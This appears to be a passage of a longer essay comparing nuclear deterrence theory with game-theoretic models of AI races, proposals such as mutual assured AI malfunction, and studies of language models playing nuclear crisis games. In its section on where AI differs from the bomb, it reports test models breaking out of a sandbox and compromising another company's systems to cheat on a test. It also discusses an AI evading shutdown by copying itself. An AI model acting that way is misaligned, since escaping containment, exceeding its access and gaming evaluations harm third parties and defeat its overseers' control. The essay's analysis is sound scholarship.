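But neither side was mainly studying nuclear threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted every threat made by a country that had the bomb, such as the American demand that Iran release its hostages in 1979, to test the common belief that having the bomb makes any threat stronger. Downes and Glaser looked for cases in which a government demanded a change and openly or tacitly threatened to use nuclear weapons. They found ten such threats since 1945, of which three plausibly succeeded: against Japan in 1945, over Cuba in 1962, and in the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

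The 30 per cent success rate comes from ten cases, so reclassifying one would change it by ten percentage points. The sample is also biased, because governments that expect to lose a confrontation usually avoid it, and those that stay in are likely to be about equally determined. Comparing their arsenals therefore predicts little about who will win, even if the arsenals influenced who chose to compete. Achen and Snidal had made a related objection to studies of failed deterrence. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this kind of selection and got the same results, but no statistical method can recover the threats that governments never had to make.

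These studies cast doubt on Brodie's confidence in 1965 that nuclear threats would usually restrain an enemy, and on the belief that a larger arsenal brings more influence. They provide much less evidence about whether nuclear weapons deter an attack, the purpose the strategists cared about most.

### One history

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Betts observes that this lack of experience made the subject attractive to theorists and easy for civilians to enter. Enthoven reportedly told a general who disputed one of his arguments, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have."

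The long peace, often cited as proof that deterrence worked, has at least two other possible explanations. Leaders may have been unwilling to start another world war regardless of how the other side could retaliate, because they remembered the last one or were horrified by nuclear weapons. Or the danger may have been considerable, and the world was lucky.

Suppose the chance of getting through 45 years of Cold War without a nuclear war was 95 per cent if deterrence was solid, 98 per cent if leaders were restrained anyway, and 64 per cent if the risk was 1 per cent a year and the world was lucky. Someone who began by thinking the three explanations equally likely should now give them about 37, 38 and 25 per cent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore slight evidence against luck and almost no help in choosing between deterrence and restraint. It is strong evidence against very high estimates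 of the danger, because at a risk of 5 per cent a year the chance of 45 years without nuclear war would have been only about 10 per cent.

Cases where the explanations predict different outcomes are more useful. The United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, which had none and was winning. That looks like restraint, but American officials also worried about how Hanoi's allies, the Soviet Union and China, would respond. During the Cuban missile crisis, fear of nuclear war influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev, as deterrence theory predicts, but so did the death of a reconnaissance pilot whom neither had meant to put in danger.

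## Game-theoretic models of AI races

Later critics could test the nuclear strategists' ideas against Cuba and Vietnam, but writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have applied the same tools to an event that has not happened, the arrival of an AI so powerful that whoever builds it first gains a decisive advantage. They usually study an AI race, in which states or companies compete to build more capable AI first and can go faster by taking less care.

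### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams trying to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Researchers still cite the model, for example in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

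A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. When µ is large, skill counts for much more than cutting corners.

Suppose two teams are racing, µ and *e* both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.008. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster is now 0.01 higher, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so both teams keep cutting safety until the two are equal, at a safety level of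 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent.

With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so the extra risk costs it only 0.002. The teams keep cutting until their safety level is 0.2. These are the chances of disaster when µ and *e* are both 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% |
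| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that giving the teams more information made the race more dangerous. Suppose both teams know that one leads by 0.3. The team behind thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, so it will take any gamble that might win. The leader can stay ahead only by lowering its safety to 0.3, where the other team would have to abandon all precautions to draw level. The average lead between two random teams is one third, so the winner's average safety is also one third.

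Less enmity greatly reduces the risk. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams that know nobody's capability choose complete safety and the risk disappears, although two teams that know everyone's capability still face a risk of about 42 per cent. Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With *e* at 0.5 and µ at 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

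The model gives reasons for merging rival projects and building trust between them. Armstrong and colleagues also noticed that keeping capabilities secret may reduce the danger while making agreements harder to reach. The model's percentages come from its assumptions, and nobody has measured µ or shown that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every team equally, and a later model depends on it.

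### Why a worse disaster may not deter

David Tan, a finance scholar, first circulated that model in December 2025 and revised it the following May. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, begins from a puzzle about deterrence. Nuclear war frightens governments out of starting one, so a race that might end in global ruin should frighten them too. Tan argues that it will not, and uses a nuclear first strike for comparison. The prize that would just justify a strike is

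*V\** = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

*I* is the loss the attacker takes from making the attempt, whatever the outcome. *D* is the loss from the catastrophe, here nuclear retaliation. π is the probability that the first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. A government that waits stays at peace, and Tan sets the payoff for this at zero.

If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, a strike with an even chance of success needs a prize of (1 + 50) / 0.5, or 102. If the enemy protects its weapons so well that π falls to 0.1, the required prize rises to (1 + 90) / 0.1, or 910. Doubling the damage to 200 raises these prizes to 202 and 1,810. In this formula, protecting weapons better and making them more destructive both strengthen deterrence.

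In the AI race, two states are close to having artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do all the mental work humans do. The first to deploy it wins the whole prize. π is now the chance that the AI is aligned, meaning it does what its makers intended. Tan assumes π rises with research time. If the learning rate is 10 per cent a year, π is about 0.1 after one year and 0.5 after seven. If the AI is not aligned, both states suffer *D*, including the one that waited.

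Suppose the prize is worth 50, π is 0.5 and *I* is 1. The state that deploys first has an expected payoff of 25 − 1 − *D*/2, and the other state has an expected payoff of −*D*/2.

| Cost of disaster | Deploying first | Letting the rival deploy first | Advantage of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −26 | −50 | 24 |
| 1,000 | −476 | −500 | 24 |

Deploying first is a terrible bet in both rows, but its payoff is still 24 higher than that of coming second. The disaster is ten times as bad in the second row, but for both states, so it cancels out of the comparison. Each state deploys if π × *V* exceeds *I*, which requires a prize above 2 when π is 0.5 and above 10 when π is 0.1.

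A state that also wanted the bet to be worth taking would wait until the prize reached 102 or 910, the same figures as in the nuclear case. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Greater damage raises the upper threshold but not the lower one, so it widens the region.

A state that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40 per cent chance, deploying first reduces the expected loss from disaster by 10 when *D* is 100, and by 100 when *D* is 1,000. Fear of disaster then speeds up the race. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run competing AI companies.

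Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI accident would calm the race, since governments would mainly learn from it that *D* is large. He proposes two remedies that change the payoffs instead. The first makes the winner share the prize. With the numbers used here, the loser would have to receive about 49.5 per cent of it for each state to wait as long as the two would jointly want. The second makes each state post a deposit, which it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster, which Tan admits is impossible if the disaster is global ruin.

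The algebra is right, but the contrast with nuclear war depends more on what happens to a state that waits than on the weapons. The nuclear formula assumes that waiting brings peace, while the AI formula assumes that the rival deploys. Schelling's first-strike threshold included the fear of being attacked, which Tan's nuclear formula leaves out. Suppose a government thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of suffering a nuclear attack if it waits. Waiting then carries an expected loss of 50, and the prize needed to justify a strike with an even chance of success drops from 102 to 2, the same as in the AI race. If both states in the AI race could count on each other to wait, neither would deploy for a prize of 50.

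Tan explains that his model covers a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is a given. An earlier RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts before the race, when each side can still choose whether to race. According to Tan, the study found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of moving first. How much the potential damage matters thus depends on whether each government thinks the other might still hold back.

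### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If a state can't trust its rival to wait, it might try to stop the rival by force. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote a strategy on these lines with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, called their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It concerns superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. The argument, which Hendrycks restated that September in an essay with Adam Khoja, a researcher at his centre, runs as follows:

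1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone else. It might even be able to destroy its rivals' nuclear forces and so escape retaliation.
2. Rivals could not rely on a promise that it would behave well. They would also suffer if it lost control of the AI, so they have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.
3. The likeliest path is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. This could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.
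4. Rivals can stop such a project. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too big and hot to bury easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block their supply of chips for months or years. Sabotage could range from a secret cyberattack to bombing the data centres.
5. A state that expects sabotage will see little point in trying for sole control.

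Hendrycks and his co-authors think the first four steps will happen whether or not anyone adopts a strategy, and they want governments to make the result less dangerous. They recommend that governments discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, agree on inspections, and set out a ladder of responses in advance, as Kahn did for nuclear war. They also advise governments not to protect AI projects so heavily that they seem to be preparing a bid for dominance. MAIM works only while data centres remain easy to hit, whereas RAND's analysts spent the 1950s trying to make bombers less vulnerable.

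Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, analysts at today's RAND, doubted in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that the threat of sabotage would deter, because a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. Suppose a successful bid is worth 100 and rivals have an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. Trying is still worth 20, minus any losses from the attempt itself. If failing leaves it no worse off than giving up, a determined state should try. To deter it, the threat must impose some further loss. The harsher responses on the ladder might do that, but with a greater risk of war.

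In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered that the threat would be useful even if it didn't stop the project. A state that wanted to go ahead would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking anyone. If it ignored warnings and kept protecting them, its rivals would know what it intended. This is a reasonable argument that the threat would slow a project down, but it claims less than the fifth step of the original argument. They also say, however, that they don't believe a state would go ahead at all costs if it expected such a response.

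Detection is a harder problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM requires governments to monitor each other's progress, and that this is more difficult than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Schelling had recognised the same problem with radar crews who mistook seagulls for bombers. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has started an intelligence recursion, and that a spy service detects 90 per cent of real recursions but raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of other cases. Of every 1,000 checks, 45 would produce a correct alarm and 95 a false one. About two in three alarms would therefore be false, and a government that attacked on every alarm would usually bomb a laboratory that had not started a recursion.

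Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that states would be tempted to attack on bad information even without MAIM, and that inspections would improve the information. They may be right about the temptation, but their reply makes MAIM depend on inspections that rivals have yet to accept. They expect the threat of sabotage to give governments a reason to accept inspections, but the same threat also gives governments a reason not to show foreigners where their data centres are weakest.

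Critics also asked what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja name the intelligence recursion as a line worth defending. David Abecassis objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections would let governments draw earlier lines with more room for error. They added that a deterrent can be vague. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on US infrastructure might lead to a nuclear response. They haven't defined "devastating," and nobody has taken down the power grid.

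The grid example is weak because the grid may be standing for other reasons, much as the long nuclear peace may have causes other than deterrence. Schelling's focal points suggest a more specific worry, because a limit that nobody has negotiated has to stand out to both sides. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish fully autonomous AI research from research in which AIs only assist, but a laboratory could move gradually from assisted to autonomous research, with AIs doing 80, then 90, then 95 per cent of the work. Two governments could honestly disagree about whether a rival had crossed the line.

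Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also pointed out that a victim of sabotage might not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this doesn't matter, because a state that expects sabotage is deterred whoever carries it out. But in the same essay they describe early, mild sabotage as a message that a rival has gone too far. The rival can't get that message unless it recognises the sabotage as deliberate, and engineers who can't tell an attack from a fault in the cooling system will just repair the cooling and continue their work.

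*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that MAIM could itself lead to military escalation, and other writers have sought ways to avoid threats of attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Mazarr at RAND, proposes restraint on both sides, with reassurance and better defences. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on surviving whatever happens rather than try to win the race or slow it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States could make an attack on its AI less likely by showing that it would not use AI to threaten other countries' survival.

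### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken

In November 2026, the law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published by the website Just Security, that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. This is much more hopeful than Tan's conclusion that rational states race. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* explains that such disagreements arise because what each side gets from cooperating or defecting determines which game the two are playing.

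Tan's formulas can produce three different games if both states have a third option, to hold back together, with a payoff of zero. In this version, if both race, each has an even chance of deploying first, so each gets the average of the two results. *D* stays at 100 and *I* at 1.

| Assumptions | Both hold back | Race while the rival holds back | Hold back while the rival races | Both race | Game |
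|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize 150, π = 0.5 | 0 | 24 | −50 | −13 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Prize 50, π = 0.5 | 0 | −26 | −50 | −38 | Stag hunt |
| Prize 150, π = 0.5, but 0.1 if both race | 0 | 24 | −50 | −83 | Chicken |

The choices are the same in every row. In the first row, racing is the better choice whatever the other state does, as defecting was for Alchian and Williams in their penny game at RAND. *Against racing to AGI* says that supporters of racing have this game in mind, but it disputes the payoffs. It argues that supporters overestimate the value of winning and overlook how far racing pushes the other side to race.

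In the second row, the prize is too small to justify the risk, so a state will hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, but it will race if it expects its rival to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that competition between the United States and China is a stag hunt, and that the reward for cooperating is partly avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as overestimating the threat from the other side.

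Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, but a collision is worse than losing. In the third row, two states racing at full speed cut the chance of a safe AI from 0.5 to 0.1, so a state that is sure its rival will race does better by letting it win. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) describes the present competition to build superintelligence as a game of chicken.

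Each game calls for a different policy. In a stag hunt, governments need to reassure each other, while in a prisoner's dilemma they need an agreement with penalties. In chicken, a government may gain by publicly committing to race, much as Schelling's generals committed to fight by burning their bridges. The danger is that both governments will do this. Offering reassurance in chicken signals to the rival that it can race safely.

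Greater damage matters again once both sides can hold back. In the first row, a state that races alone gains 24 when the disaster does 100 in damage. If the damage rises above 148, it expects to lose by racing alone, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. This agrees with the result Tan reports from the RAND study. Martin and Kelly's conclusion is therefore plausible if governments believe that the disaster would be bad enough, or the prize small enough. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

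In a stag hunt, a government still has to decide how far to trust its rival. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, writes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. The confidence required depends on the payoffs. With a prize of 50, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 32 per cent chance that its rival will. With a prize of 100, just short of the point where the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, it needs to be more than 96 per cent sure. The higher threshold makes inspection much more important. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can limit the development of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

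Writers also disagree about the size of the prize. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, disputes that the race has a finish line and predicts only small rewards for a temporary lead. If that is right, few governments would take large risks to be first. Another Lawfare article treats domination as a more serious danger but still recommends a truce, especially when the two countries are close, because a truce would preserve the balance of power. Armstrong and his colleagues give another reason for a truce in a close race, because the leading team in their model takes the fewest precautions when its lead is small.

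A truce is less attractive to a rival that is behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Suppose that, in the second row of the table, a freeze is worth −30 to China because it is behind. China would then rather race alone, at −26, than join the freeze, so it would race whatever Washington did. Salib wants the United States to be ready to use a threat to push China towards a deal that binds both countries. If the threat made racing 10 worse for China, racing alone would be worth −36, and joining the freeze would again be China's best reply to American restraint.

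Manheim also wants to change the payoffs through a public agreement under which any state that breaks ranks would face a penalty larger than its gain. In the first row, a penalty of more than 24 would make the game a stag hunt. But it would be hard to punish a state that has just won overwhelming power. Manheim answers that the agreement would also show a future superintelligence what ought to be done about the state that created it. That argument relies on the AI being willing to act against its makers.

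None of these writers can look up the value of the prize, the odds of a safe AI or the cost of a disaster, and the game also depends on what each government thinks the other believes. Suppose the prize is worth 50 to both governments, but each thinks it is worth 150 to the other. Each would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same, but each expects its rival to race, so both race. Each can then expect to lose 38, when neither would have lost anything if both had held back.

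## How well the nuclear parallel fits AI

The race models use mathematics from nuclear strategy, and politicians also draw on nuclear history when they talk about AI. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire the most advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that writers have compared AI to at least fifty other things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has won out over the others.

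### Where AI differs from the bomb

Nuclear weapons have one purpose and belong only to governments, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and companies build most of it and sell it to the public. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that this difference makes the analogy "conceptually flawed" as a basis for policy. Critics also point out that software is harder to detect than uranium, that AI changes faster than any treaty body could, and that no AI disaster has yet united governments as Hiroshima briefly did.

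Wohlstetter and Schelling had to predict how a handful of leaders in Moscow would act, but selling AI to the public changes who has to be deterred. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. In both cases one person makes a decision that could harm millions. But a president's order would kill within half an hour, while the harm from a released AI would come later, when people misused it. If a hundred million people use a model and one in ten million of them wants to cause mass deaths, that is ten people. Nobody can identify them in advance, and they may have no city to threaten in retaliation.

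Gibbons still finds the comparison useful as a warning about giving one person so much power. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to approve a launch. Most AI companies could adopt a similar rule without a treaty.

AI can also fail without any attack or threat from a rival state. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a sandbox, a sealed computer environment, and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on the test. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, uses the incident to ask whether deterrence theory applies to AI at all. An enemy can deter a state by threatening its cities and people, but a misaligned AI has neither. Its developers can threaten to switch it off, but the threat works only if the AI foresees the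 punishment and values its own survival. A system that can be copied to another server in moments may not do both.

Gunitsky, a political scientist, prefers a comparison with civil-military relations. A government needs an army strong enough to defend it, but such an army could also overthrow it. Rulers who fear a coup promote loyal officers over able ones, split up the command and keep units from sharing information, which makes the army worse at fighting other states. Similarly, a company that confines its AI gives up some of what the AI could do. The comparison fits the July incident much better than deterrence does. Its weakness is that a ruler knows roughly what ambitious generals want, while an AI company may not know what its training has produced.

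The race models don't represent this kind of failure well. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety because it would gain nothing by cutting corners, so all the danger comes from competition. That is a fair way to isolate the effect of competition, but it assumes that the team knows how to make its AI safe and only has to decide whether to do it. Tan's model does better because its AI becomes safer only with years of research, so even a state without rivals would take a risk by deploying early.

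Mutual assured AI malfunction is a proposal to deter rivals by threatening to sabotage their data centres. Gunitsky's objection does not apply to it, because it is aimed at states, which do have something to lose. But such threats could not have prevented the July incident, which happened during a company's ordinary testing.

### What its defenders claim

Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, thinks critics who list the differences between AI and nuclear technology have missed how scholars use the analogy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Few of them proposed copying a nuclear institution unchanged. The works used nuclear history for concepts, warnings about what had failed, and precedents for ambitious proposals.

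The warnings are the most convincing part of the nuclear parallel. In 1946 the United States offered, under the Baruch Plan, to put atomic energy under the control of an international body, and the Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz covers, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a way to lock in America's lead, and that an AI agreement that freezes one country's advantage will look just as unfair to its rivals. Salib expects this problem with China, and the Baruch Plan is historical evidence for it.

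The philosopher Toby Ord drew another warning from the Manhattan Project's failure to keep its secrets from Soviet spies. He argues against proposals to leave most AI safety research until just before anyone builds a very powerful system, when researchers would know what they were dealing with. Even with security as tight as that at Los Alamos, he says, the main ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for the research. His argument requires only that spies can steal ideas, not that AI resembles a bomb, and stealing software is presumably easier than stealing a factory for enriching uranium.

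Other scholars look for things in AI that inspectors could count. Advanced computer chips come from a concentrated supply chain, so some want governments to control them much as they control uranium. Mauricio Baker studied how inspectors checked nuclear treaties and argues that checking AI agreements could become about as manageable, if governments focus on chips and start preparing the methods now. But chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to find. Trained models, unlike uranium, can also be copied, so once someone publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone with enough hardware can run it.

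The history of nuclear safety may be more useful than the history of nuclear strategy. Jeffrey Ding examined when the United States shared safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that sharing complex technologies required close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets about its own weapons. AI companies would face the same difficulty in helping a competitor make its systems safer. Hatz also includes newer studies of nuclear power stations, which are built by companies and can have accidents without any enemy action. Some of these studies propose that AI developers should have to show in advance that certain risks are below a set limit, as modern reactor operators do.

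Hatz's review shows how scholars use the analogy, but not whether it leads to better policy. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so the review would probably have excluded a historian who studied the Baruch Plan and concluded that it had nothing to teach about AI. Hatz also reports that several of the scholars admit a more basic limit, that there has been only one nuclear age to learn from.

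Nuclear specialists have started to work on the question themselves. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), founded by Manhattan Project veterans, reported on a meeting where experts discussed which lessons of the nuclear age apply to AI and how AI might reduce nuclear risks. AI could also increase those risks. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that it can help armed forces track mobile missiles and submarines, which were supposed to solve Wohlstetter's problem of vulnerability.

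### Language models in nuclear crises

Some researchers have put AI models in roles like those of Kennedy and Khrushchev. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Newer versions have since replaced all three. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

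On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced what they intended to do and then chose what they would really do. A model could bluff by announcing one action and choosing another. The 30 possible actions, adapted from Kahn's ladder, ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in occasional accidents, in which the game replaced a player's choice with a more violent one and only that player knew it was a mistake.

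At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Three games reached all-out war, two of them because an accident pushed GPT-5.2 beyond what it had chosen. Payne could observe the opponent's reply to 268 nuclear threats or attacks, and the opponent de-escalated in only 25 per cent of those cases. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred in these games. The 25 per cent figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because there is no baseline to compare it with. Nuclear threats more than doubled the rate of de-escalation if opponents de-escalated after 10 per cent of ordinary military moves, but lowered it if they did so after 40 per cent. The count also leaves out any move that ended the game, since the opponent had no next turn in which to reply, and most games ended with one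 side winning outright. Achen and Snidal's objection to Lebow applies here too, because every game began in the middle of a crisis, and studying only crises cannot show how often deterrence prevents them.

A second study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gave very different results. It asked eight models to recommend one step at a time to real countries.

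| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Play a whole crisis against another model | Choose one answer from a short list |
| Models | 3 | 8 |
| Size | 21 games | 151 scenarios, about 380,000 answers |
| Countries | Invented | Real |
| Use of nuclear weapons | In 95% of games | In under 2% of answers about crises |

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's study, but in under 2 per cent of its answers about crises in the study by Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A player with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one at least once in about 28 per cent of sixteen-turn games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up. Payne's games had a winner and a loser, and some included a warning that an opportunity might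 not come again. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

That contrast is the most useful finding in Payne's study. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game it played against another model, so anyone who tested it only in those games would have thought it almost too cautious. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't be sure that time pressure alone made the difference. Still, a company checking whether a model is safe has good reason to test it under several kinds of pressure.

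Jensen and colleagues found that the models' advice was often inconsistent. They put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions about crises. For 24 per cent of the crisis questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some answers and something milder in others. In otherwise identical situations, the models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference may be bias or may reflect the two countries' actual policies, and the study wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

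The list of answers also shaped the results. On arms control, the models could only cooperate or refuse, much like the players in a prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers added "None of the above" in a small follow-up, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. In all 14, they suggested cooperating on certain conditions, which is how governments usually cooperate.

Neither study is much evidence of how governments would act. The models had nothing to lose, and no cabinet, army or voters. The human players in RAND's political game and in later American crisis games had nothing to lose either, but they hardly ever used nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. Payne found support for Kahn's and Schelling's ideas in the models' reasoning, but he had given the models a list of actions based on Kahn's ladder. Their training text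 also very likely included Kahn and Schelling, so their reasoning may resemble Schelling's only because people have written a lot about him.

Payne wants to use games played by language models to explore many more crises than human players could, once researchers know where the models reason like people and where they don't. He doesn't suggest letting a model make nuclear decisions. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) thinks attention to Payne's study has distracted people from more realistic dangers. Armed forces are spending billions on AI, but not to make nuclear decisions, and authoritarian rulers are especially unlikely to hand theirs over. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. Jensen and colleagues worry about a more ordinary use of AI, in which an official asks a model to draft the options a leader will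 choose from. The models they tested almost never recommended using nuclear weapons, but they recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent of answers about crises, depending on the model.

### Who frames the danger

In 1945 the people who had built the bomb were the first to warn the public about it, and the builders of AI have done the same. In 2023 leading AI scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a regulator like the one for American nuclear power plants (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that almost everyone at the two leading companies thought AI had a decent chance of killing everybody by 2030. *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (Merchant, 2026), by a technology journalist who doesn't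 believe this will happen, describes other safety researchers joining in, some of whom still work at those companies.

People then began comparing their odds of doom. Gunitsky lists 10 to 20 per cent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 20 per cent from Elon Musk, and 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei. There are no past cases from which to calculate such odds, so Gunitsky regards them as statements of confidence that look more precise than they are. Rapoport made the same complaint about the nuclear strategists in 1964, but the AI estimates come from the scientists and company heads.

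Gunitsky asks where the social scientists are, and has seen almost nobody in international relations study how a threat to the whole species affects world politics. One exception was Nathan Sears, who died in 2023 at thirty-five. In his 2022 dissertation at Toronto, he argued that nuclear war, climate catastrophe and AI make each state's survival depend on what other states do. He thought treating such threats as matters of national security could make them worse.

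The complaint is fair about that large question but overstated if it means that social scientists have ignored AI. Political scientists wrote many of the works in Hatz's review, some of them before 2020. RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) partly from scholars of international relations. People who work on AI and on nuclear policy also meet. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) shows a July 2026 panel on AI in nuclear weapons systems that seated an OpenAI employee beside a Nobel-winning physicist and several arms-control experts. But few people know both subjects well. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours that AI experts aren't experts on nuclear deterrence and nuclear experts aren't necessarily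 up to date on AI.

Outsiders also depend on the builders of AI for longer than they did on the physicists. By 1946 Brodie could work from a few published facts, such as that one bomb could wreck most of a city, and those facts stayed true long enough to build a theory on. The abilities of AI change every few months, and the companies see them first. An outsider who reasons from last year's models risks repeating Blackett's mistake about the size of hydrogen bombs.

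The order of events also differed. RAND's analysts began modelling nuclear war after the bomb existed, whereas Armstrong, Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published their race model in 2013, about a decade before most people had used a chatbot. The sabotage proposal's main author, Hendrycks, is a computer scientist. So the people who framed AI as a strategic race came largely from philosophy and computer science, and no group like RAND's economists displaced the scientists.

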